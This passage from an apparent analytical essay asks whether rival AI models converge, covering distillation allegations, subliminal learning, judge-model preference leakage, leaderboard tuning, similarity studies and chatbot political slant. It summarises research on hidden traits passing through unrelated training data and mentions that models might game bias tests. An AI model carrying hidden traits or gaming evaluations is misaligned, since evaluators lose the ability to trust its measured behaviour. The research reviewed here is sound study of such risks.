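Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025 and connect it with R1 and another model, V3. But they list GPT-5 among the teacher models, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could have influenced only later versions of DeepSeek's models.

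The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic says it traced each campaign through internet addresses, request data and shared infrastructure. But it sells a competing product and has consistently favoured export restrictions against China, as Semafor notes. American developers also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission, according to Computer Weekly. In October, Anthropic also accused the Chinese company Z.ai, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

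If the allegations are broadly true, competition drives this copying, which lets a company catch up with its rivals for a fraction of the time and money. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports Anthropic's claim that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's launch. The alleged copying is also mostly one-way, with trailing developers copying the leaders, as in the case where only the second developer copies.

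Competition also gives leading companies a reason to resist copying. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new defences have reduced the data harvested from Claude by 90–99%, though no outsider has confirmed the figure. Some defences could affect which traits pass to the copy. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), CISA and other agencies advise providers to vary their answers to suspected copiers or make the style inconsistent. A model trained on such answers would copy the original model's style less faithfully.

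A model trained on a teacher's answers may pick up its skills without picking up many of its values. Most of the alleged campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, and answers on those subjects contain little about contested questions such as the death penalty. A developer could take 20% of its coding examples from a rival and almost none of its examples on contested questions. Anthropic also warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Distillation might therefore make rivals' models similar in ability but leave them very different in what they refuse.

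DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. If so, DeepSeek was using a rival company's model to make its own follow a policy that the rival did not share.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud and colleagues, suggested that a student model could pick up a teacher's values even if a developer copied only the teacher's code or maths. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

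The effect did not appear when teacher and student had different base models (the models that pre-training produces). This greatly limits the danger between companies such as Anthropic and Google, which each pre-train their own models. A preference hidden in code that Claude writes should not reach Gemini this way. It could still pass between successive models from one company, or between models from two companies that build on the same open-weight model. Only hidden traits need a shared base model to spread. If a teacher openly argues against the death penalty, a student with any base model can learn that view by training on the argument.

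*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile even when the teacher and student share a base model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added. The researchers trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before the training, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned a wolf. Afterwards, the share was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

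The test also had to use the same system prompt as training. At rank 32, the student's share of wolf answers dropped from 50% to 13% when the researchers left the prompt out. A Llama model didn't pick up hidden preferences at all.

Calling the effect an "artifact" may be a slight overstatement. Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in GPT-4o and related models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, and Nief and colleagues could study only open-weight models, so some commercial training might transmit hidden traits. Still, this could matter much for competition only if a company built its model on the same base model as a rival's.

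### AI models as judges

Developers also use other companies' models to decide which answers are better. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) describes two examples disclosed by the Allen Institute, an American non-profit. For Tulu 3, which the institute built on Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the institute trained Tulu 3 to imitate the best-rated ones. For OLMo 3, the institute treated an answer from Alibaba's Qwen 3 as better than one from a much smaller model in half of the preference data.

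A judge's preferences could spread in this way, but they are hard to detect unless several judges grade the same work. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, trained student models on each set of answers, and had the teachers compare the students' answers. For each pair of judges, they calculated how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 20%. The pair's score is the mean of the two judges' excesses.

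The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 24% with one student model and 28% with another. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two already had similar preferences. The bias was weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on subjective ones.

When the researchers used a student's answers to train a second student, the original teacher still favoured the second student, with a score of 19–22%. A company's model could therefore pick up a rival's habits through a third company's model, without training on the rival's directly.

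Those habits seem to be mostly stylistic. In a later version of the test, with a newer Gemini model as one judge, the score for the GPT and Gemini students was 17.5%. It fell to 9.0% when the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when they removed the formatting. The teachers mostly could not identify their own students' work, though a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82% of the time. The transfer was much weaker, at 5%, when the teachers chose between answers instead of writing them.

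Parikh asked whether a judge can shape a student's opinions on subjects that hardly appear in the training data. Across 102 models, he found that the brand a model names first often differs from the one it picks when he asks for advice. Models name Nike but pick Brooks for running shoes, and name WhatsApp but pick Signal for messages. He then followed three open models through each stage of their training. The probability of the picked brand rose by 11 to 24 percentage points when the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Yet among 260,000 such pairs for OLMo 3, the picked brand appeared in only three of the better answers to relevant requests.

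GPT-4o had rated Tulu 3's answers, and Tulu 3's choice of brand moved 8 points towards the one GPT-4o would recommend, with a margin of error from 2 to 14 points. Parikh had to consult the current GPT-4o instead of the version that did the rating, and all three open models come from one laboratory. The result is only early evidence that a rating model's preferences can spread to subjects it did not rate.

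Parikh places the change late in training, whereas Fortier and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers already resemble one another after the first stage of post-training. The findings are compatible, because pre-training can make several answers likely and later training can promote one of them. Parikh found that his models leaned towards the recommended brands right after pre-training when the sentence was phrased as advice.

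Competition plays only a modest part in passing traits between developers' models. Using a model as a judge costs less than hiring people, and competing companies have more reason to save time and money. But the clearest documented cases come from a non-profit institute.

### Human raters, leaderboards and borrowed features

People who rate answers could have a similar effect. If several providers hired the same annotation firm, the same workers might decide what counts as a good answer for all of them. Sharing a contractor could save money, but a company has a reason to avoid one that works for its rivals, because the instructions to raters reveal what it is trying to build. Even if companies did share a contractor, different instructions could lead the same workers to reward different values. Outsiders usually see neither the contracts nor the instructions, so they can't easily tell how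 large the effect is.

Providers that hire raters through entirely separate firms might still end up with similar models if raters generally share the same tastes. Parikh cites research in which human raters rewarded assertive answers. Such a common preference would make every provider's chatbot sound more confident, and would do the same to a monopolist's.

Competition plays an obvious role in leaderboards, because companies tune their models to beat one another on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, and 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

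Part of the advantage is luck. If 27 versions are equally good but chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points above the versions' true level. This raises the company's score without changing what its model is like. But if the versions' answers differ in length or tone, choosing the top scorer also selects the style that voters prefer, and rivals who do the same will move towards that style.

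Votes are also useful as training data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of data from the site. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows how well a developer can fit a model to the site's users, but it is little evidence of whether the model became better at anything else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

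Google and OpenAI received an estimated 40% of the data between them, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. Leaderboard tuning may therefore have pulled the largest companies' models together more than smaller companies' models. Several of the researchers disclosed that they had something to gain from the criticism. They worked for Cohere, which had submitted open-weight models to the site and felt that it had received too little attention.

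Since the votes reward style much more directly than values, tuning for them should mainly make styles converge.

A company can also imitate a rival's popular feature, such as remembering earlier conversations or writing tables, without training on the rival's outputs. This works much like Wei and colleagues' game, in which platforms adopt whatever attracts the most users. The imitator still decides how to build the feature, so it need not take on the rival's politics. In practice, imitation and distillation can overlap. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models to develop reasoning for R1, and someone who saw only the finished product could not tell which method had been used.

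### Training towards a company's own target

In the worked example, nothing reopens the gap after copying closes it. Suppose instead that after each round of copying, each developer post-trains its model, moving it halfway towards a target. In the last row of the table, both developers use the same target, 3, which might be the answer most leaderboard voters prefer.

| What the developers do | Positions after one generation | Positions after two | Final gap |
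|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy 20%, no targets | 2 and 8 | 3.2 and 6.8 | 0 |
| Only the second copies 20%, no targets | 0 and 8 | 0 and 6.4 | 0 |
| Both copy 20%, separate targets of 0 and 10 | 1 and 9 | 1.3 and 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Both copy 20%, shared target of 3 | 2.5 and 5.5 | 3.1 and 4.0 | 0 |

With separate targets, each generation's gap is 0.3 times the previous gap plus 5. A gap of 10 shrinks to 8, then to 7.4, and settles at 7.1, even though the developers keep copying. If they moved their models only a quarter of the way to the targets each time, the gap would settle at 4.5. A company that cares about a trait can keep it distinctive by moving its model toward its own target each generation. Competition can widen or narrow the gap, because it influences whether companies choose separate targets or the same one.

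One of Parikh's results seems to show developers training their models towards separate targets. When he asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. Anthropic might not have sought this commercial advantage, since a model that learns it is Claude may simply mention itself more often. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than other companies' models did, so providers evidently don't steer their models towards everything they sell. The same explanation would fit Grok's mostly left-leaning answers if The Decoder is right that Grok inherited them and if xAI corrected only the subjects that mattered to it.

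A company can only set a target for a trait it has noticed. The models Parikh tested usually say ketchup when asked to name a sauce, but say pesto when asked to choose one. In the smaller version of OLMo 3, the probability of pesto rose from 5% after pre-training to 67% after training on preferences. The Allen Institute, which developed OLMo 3, presumably had no target for sauces. Small leanings in moral or political advice could spread between companies in the same way, as long as nobody tests for them.

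## Measured similarity and difference in ideas, value choices and cooperation

When researchers put the same questions to models from many companies, how similar the answers are depends heavily on the kind of question. Models tend to give similar answers when asked for a metaphor or the name of a tree, but their answers often differ when a request sets one value against another.

### Metaphors, mottos and other open-ended answers

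*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. The researchers searched logs of real chatbot conversations, collected 26,070 requests that each had many acceptable answers, and picked 100 for testing. More than 70 models answered each of the 100 requests 50 times, and the paper gives detailed results for 25 of the models.

The similarity scores for the answers come from an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each score is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

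When two models answered the same request, the average similarity of their answers was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, but both were Qwen models, so the match is weak evidence about rivals.

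Models also repeated themselves. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.

In the study's most famous example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed a large group that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and compared their ratings with those of the automated raters that developers use in post-training. The automated ratings matched the human ones less well when the answers were about equally good. A rater that favours one of several equally good answers could teach a model to keep giving it. Some of the mismatch, though, is a statistical effect, because correlations shrink when ratings hardly vary.

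### A stricter baseline

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected to the metaphor example, the baseline and the proposed remedy.

They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They also reanalysed 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 open-weight models. Claude Fable 5 recorded what each answer compared time to. Some answers contained several comparisons, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

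| Time is compared to | New answers | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The answers therefore contained one dominant comparison and many rare ones, rather than two main groups. This correction does not make the models look more varied, since 90% agreement on one metaphor is more uniform than an even split between two. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but add that time was an unusually favourable example because, of the 12 topics they tried, it was the one on which individual models repeated themselves most.

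Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more damaging. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they will look far more alike than answers to unrelated requests, even if they have no idea in common. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues grouped answers by idea in two ways, and the typical similarity between answers from different groups was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method.

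| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by their embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs reported in *Artificial Hivemind* | 81% | 61% |

Even under this stricter test, the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But both answers in each original pair came from the same model, which Jiang and colleagues had set to sample more widely than usual. The result is therefore good evidence that each model repeats itself, but weaker evidence that rivals' models resemble one another.

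The relevant figures for rivals are the average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models. The least similar pairs of models are barely above the baseline for different ideas, and the most similar are about 0.1 above it. This comparison is rough because it sets averages against medians and the two studies used partly different models.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. They would all come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers, and from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to the figure for distinct models, so the overlap is less dramatic than it may first look.

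Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues object to the proposed remedy for the repetition. By their account, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers had to change how they train models, because a sampling method meant to increase variety had helped only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that there was no good evidence that this method increases variety. Changing the prompt worked better. One version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out which metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it. The most common idea's share fell from 48% of the answers that a labeller could classify to about 35%, but more answers became impossible to classify, and the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

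The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious. It presents sampling methods, alongside training, as an important part of the solution, and describes the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

Providers could easily add these if customers rewarded the result, just as they could add instructions to be politically neutral. But few customers may notice the repetition, because someone who asks for one metaphor doesn't see the thousands of other metaphors that mention a river.

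Neither study establishes whether models are less varied than people. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so people might favour that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them, and did not use the results.

### One-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and told them to reply with one word. Parikh checked whether answers matched instead of comparing their embeddings, so shared style and formatting could not make them look more alike.

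In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80% of the answers. For example, 95% of the answers for trees were "oak", and 95% of those for tools were "hammer". When Parikh simply told the models to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Models that didn't give the most common answer often gave the second most common one. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

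Parikh scored each model by how unusual its answers were. If a share p of the other models' answers match a given answer, that answer scores:

−log₂ p

An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3 bits. A small correction handles answers that no other model gave. A model's score is the average over all its answers, so a low score means it mostly gives the same answers as the other models.

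Models from leading American companies averaged 1.54 bits and those from Chinese companies 1.59, which is practically the same. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model, at 1.00. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least conventional, at 5.30, but some of its unusual answers were wrong, such as naming a barometer as a kind of weather. Models that hobbyists and small developers had tuned to have a distinct persona averaged 2.50.

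As a human baseline, this study uses first answers that psychologists had previously recorded from American undergraduates in 20 of the same categories. On average, the students' favourite answer made up 36% of their responses, while the models' favourite made up 69% of theirs. Only 31% of the students said oak. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories.

The comparison is imperfect because the students answered around 2004 and listed as many examples as they could rather than choosing one. They were also a narrow group, but a broader one would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. The result also holds without pooling eight answers from each model. When Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer got 75% of the votes among the models and 34% among the students.

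So rival models give more similar answers than people do, at least when the answers are one word long. Someone who asks three chatbots for ideas may get much less variety than someone who asks three friends.

Some differences between companies remain. For each model, Parikh looked for the other model with the most similar unusual answers. In 56 of 93 cases, that model belonged to the same family, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendency to give rare answers. Product settings also matter. For 25 models that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, the average score was 1.54 with the usual settings and 2.10 without reasoning. Two providers that turn on reasoning by default may therefore make their chatbots more alike without changing how they train them.

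Answers that named values were among the most varied. When asked to name a virtue, models chose honesty most often, but in only 23% of answers. This doesn't show that the models hold different values, because a model that names courage may treat a user's request the same way as one that names honesty.

### Whether models' ideas are converging

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend in 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests and took a standard creativity test that asked for unusual uses for ten everyday objects.

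The researchers sorted the models into nine groups by release date. Within each group, they measured the distance between answers from different providers, calculated as 1 minus the cosine similarity. They then fitted a straight line to the distances over time.

| Task | Distance in the earliest group | Distance in the latest group | Average change per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for objects | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
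| Open-ended requests | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

The fall in distance between providers' models is evidence of convergence. The distance fell by more than a fifth on the creativity test but by only about 4% on the open-ended requests, where most of the fall came after the start of 2025. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time choosing a random model to represent each provider in each group, and the distance fell every time.

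Those repetitions rule out a lucky choice of models, but not other explanations. The earliest groups contain few models and have the most influence on the trend. Later groups include more providers, so the companies being compared also change. Each model answered each prompt only once, and Patel and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

Style could also explain part of the trend. The researchers treated each model's whole list of uses as a single text and have not yet checked the effect of length. If companies adopted the same list format over these years, the embeddings could have moved closer together even if the ideas did not. Formatting did change during part of this period, with bold text becoming more common in Caoui's LMArena data.

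Parikh's one-word answers are free of this problem, and they give a less uniform picture. Lower scores mean more conventional answers.

| Provider | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5, 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.24 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.11 | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 1.13 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, 1.82 | Grok 4.5, 1.17 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 1.00 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1.98 |

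Qwen's models also became more conventional, while DeepSeek's scores rose and fell. Anthropic's earlier models became more conventional too, with scores falling from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, but some of its newer models then became less so. Across six large providers, newer models gave slightly more conventional answers on average. But when Parikh looked at small and large models separately, the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

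Patel and colleagues compare models released at about the same time, while Parikh compares every model with one pool that contains many recent models. Together, their results make it likely that several companies' models have become more alike in the ideas they offer. However, the change is modest on ordinary requests, and Anthropic's models have recently become less conventional.

### Requests that set two values against each other

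Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, produced more than 410,000 requests that make a chatbot choose between competing values. For example, a manager might ask for a paragraph, with no caveats, that promises the board a 50% saving from moving to the cloud. The chatbot can follow the instruction or protect the company from a claim that may be false.

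They started from a list of 3,307 values that other researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs from this list and had Claude and OpenAI models write a request for each pair that brought the two values into conflict. The models also wrote two more versions of each request, in which the user clearly favoured one of the values.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each of the two values in a request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched each model's answer to the closest description. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value and used the larger as their measure of disagreement.

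A disagreement counted as high if the standard deviation of the models' scores reached 1.5. For example, if six models score 1 and six score 4, the standard deviation is 1.5. If eleven models score 3 and one scores 6, it is about 0.8, so one dissenting model is not enough to make a disagreement high.

Models disagreed strongly on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 varied requests, or nearly a quarter. The researchers had designed the requests to be difficult, so models probably disagree much less often in everyday use.

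In one request, a user whose father had died asked for a letter in the father's voice, with his nickname for the user and his favourite sayings. Three Claude models offered sympathy but declined to write as the father, while most other models treated the request as harmless. Both responses are considerate, so the difference is horizontal. Some bereaved people would want the letter, and others would find it disturbing.

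Zhang and colleagues examined 43,960 of the high-disagreement requests to see which values each model favoured. They used Claude 4 Opus to list the values that set each model's answer apart from the others, then sorted these values into 26 categories.

| Models | Values they expressed more often |
|---|---|
| Claude | Ethical responsibility, intellectual integrity |
| OpenAI's models | Efficiency, professional and technical excellence |
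| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | Emotional depth, critical thinking |

In many categories, models from the same company resembled one another more than they resembled rivals' models. In other categories, including business effectiveness and social equity, models did not group by company. Some models expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as another model did.

These results are good evidence that providers' models differ, but they exaggerate by how much. The researchers counted values only in answers to requests that had already produced strong disagreement, and asked specifically what made each answer distinctive. They tested only one model each from Google and xAI, and it might not be typical of the company. A Claude model also wrote the scoring scales and judged the answers, and it may have been more likely to credit answers with ethical responsibility when they resembled its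 own. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or were in its fellowship programme.

A different method can suggest that models' values are nearly identical. Parikh cites a Center for AI Safety dashboard on which models have to choose between options, and reports that they rank the options in almost the same way. The two results needn't conflict, because models could agree on most comparisons and still disagree on tens of thousands of requests that researchers designed to bring out their differences.

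Models from the same company also disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found high disagreement among OpenAI's five models on 26,295 requests and among Anthropic's models on 20,790. OpenAI's published model specification contains principles that can conflict, such as assuming that users mean well and avoiding help with dangerous activities. Three models that judged whether answers complied with the specification agreed with one another only about 70% of the time. A shared specification therefore doesn't ensure similar models, even within one company.

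### Cooperation in games

Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. A player always earns more in a given round by defecting, but both earn more when they cooperate than when they both defect.

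Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on this game and 37 others. He labelled the options with neutral letters so that the positive associations of the word "cooperate" could not affect a model's choice. Most games lasted ten rounds, and he told the models this in advance.

The models performed similarly in games that reward coordination, such as those where both players gain by making the same choice. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 6% of the average. Scores varied more for strategic depth, which measures how well a model reasons about what others will do. They ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 11% of the average.

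Models' cooperation rates across ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to an analysis of many experiments that Affonso cites.

| Provider | Small models, oldest to newest | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% | GPT-5.4 48.4% |
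| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2% |
| Anthropic | Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, 39–40% | Four Sonnet and Opus models, 69.0–71.5% |

The 70-point gap is between one of the smallest models and one of the largest. Among the larger models in the table, the gap is only about 23 points. The models also faced different opponents. The 16 mostly small models played one another and simple programs with fixed strategies, while the nine larger ones played only the programs, once in each condition.

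This matters because a model's cooperation depends on its opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated but only 4.5% after its opponent defected, so its overall rate would fall sharply against less cooperative opponents. Affonso's trial counts are also inconsistent, since the two groups' figures add up to about 57,900 but he gives a total of 51,906.

The comparisons between generations are fairer, because all the small models in the table took part under the same conditions. OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, and Google's became much more cooperative. The older GPT-4o Mini was 42 percentage points more cooperative than Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the newer GPT-5 Mini was about 50 points less cooperative than Gemini 3 Flash. The gap reversed direction without shrinking, so comparing only its size across generations would not reveal the change.

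Affonso describes the provider as the main predictor of cooperation. This fits Anthropic's larger models, whose cooperation rates are within 2.5 points of one another. But OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so for these two companies the provider is a poor predictor of how a model will play. Affonso also writes that a business that replaces GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. On his own figures, the defection rate would rise from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double.

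Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 differed in the final round in a way that the overall rates don't show. Nobody can punish a player for defecting in round ten, so a player that cares only about its own points should defect then. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten.

Claude might value cooperation for its own sake, or it might not have worked out that the last round is different. Affonso acknowledges that his design cannot separate these explanations. The apparent difference in values could therefore be partly a difference in reasoning.

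The games are also very different from what most people do with chatbots. The points are worth nothing, no user asks for help, and a model may treat a game as a puzzle with a textbook solution. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the goal he gave the models, but did not do so on a large scale. The results would matter most for AI agents that negotiate or buy things on people's behalf, but these agents might behave differently with real money at stake.

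### Right answers, shared defaults and deliberate choices

Affonso suggests that models learn from similar pre-training text how to compete and coordinate, while each company's post-training shapes how much they cooperate. On this view, models converge on questions that have a right answer but differ when the developer has to choose.

Two models can agree on questions with a right answer simply because both are accurate. If each answers 95% of such questions correctly, both must be correct on at least 90%, even if their developers have nothing in common. Shared mistakes, which none of these six studies counts, would be stronger evidence of a common influence, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. They would also matter more to users, who cannot catch an error by checking a second chatbot that makes the same one.

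But the lack of a right answer doesn't make models differ. Any common tree would have been acceptable, yet 95% of the answers were oak. A better explanation may be that companies care how their models respond to a grieving user but not which tree they name. Where no company aims for a particular answer, the models keep the defaults they picked up from shared data and one another.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. Claude models consistently emphasised ethical responsibility, which Anthropic deliberately trains for. The researchers suspect that developers pay less attention to values such as business effectiveness, where models did not group by company. But lack of attention does not always produce similarity. OpenAI may not have intended to make its small models less cooperative, and the change could be a side effect of other training.

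All six studies compare models from different companies, but none compares models that faced more competition with models that faced less. Patel and colleagues come closest, because their data cover years in which more providers entered the market. During those years, companies also copied one another's models and more chatbot answers appeared on the web, so the falling distance could have several causes.

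OLMo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute, tended to use much the same metaphors as commercial models, and Parikh found a similar match in one-word answers. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the 105 models' most common answer 57% of the time, close to the 63% average for those models. Models can therefore be similar in this way even when their developer doesn't compete for customers. Competition may still contribute indirectly, because the institute uses commercial companies' models to help train its own.

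## Political slant as owners intend it and as tests find it

Politics is one of the few subjects on which providers have published how they want their chatbots to behave, so outsiders can compare the results with the aims. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI describe much the same aim. But a model from OpenAI and one from xAI favored opposite parties when Convovo, a research and design studio, made them choose candidates in the 2026 American midterm elections. OpenAI's picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and xAI's picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

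### What the companies say they want

In its model specification, OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default, and a spokesperson told Schaul that the company works to "measure and reduce political bias". Google told him it designs Gemini to give balanced answers that favour no ideology. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to volunteer opinions on heated political questions, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the company as wanting answers that help users "reach their own conclusions". xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion", according to AI Central's *The Hidden Agenda*, an essay on regulation.

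None of the four promises a slant. Musk attacks other chatbots as "woke", but he presents Grok as more truthful, which is a claim of vertical superiority. Anyone choosing a chatbot from these statements alone would find little horizontal difference in politics.

The aims can still lead to different answers. When Schaul asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Gemini's answer was balanced, but a company aiming for truth or objectivity could reasonably want its model to give only the argument against. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI would make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible. Since people disagree about what neutral means, he thought users should be able to personalise it.

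Anthropic and OpenAI have also built tests of political bias. Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that favour left-leaning and right-leaning viewpoints, and scores how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*, a summary of an Axios report, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for evenhandedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

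A model can score high on such a test and still have a strong slant. For example, it might write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, but argue against the death penalty whenever a user asks what a state should do. It would score well because it treats the two requests evenly, even though it leans left by default. Brookings adds that outsiders cannot tell how the companies developed their tests or whether a model could game them.

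### Grok from its launch to the midterms

xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX, launched Grok in late 2023. Within two weeks, conservatives were complaining about its answers on diversity programmes and transgender rights. Musk replied that the internet text it had learned from was "overrun with woke nonsense" and that Grok would get better, according to The New Republic's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*. This is an opinion piece hostile to Musk, but it gives a detailed chronology. Musk was blaming his own product's slant on data that it shared with its rivals.

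The left-leaning slant persisted. AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024) describes a study of 24 models, including Grok, whose answers were largely progressive. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Points Out That Elon Musk’s “Anti-Woke” Grok AI* recounts that Altman asked Grok who would make the better president, and Grok argued for Kamala Harris.

In mid-2025 Musk began to correct individual Grok answers in public. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk said it was "parroting legacy media", and after an update in July it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Also in July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised to fix it by morning, and the next day's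 version named low birth rates instead.

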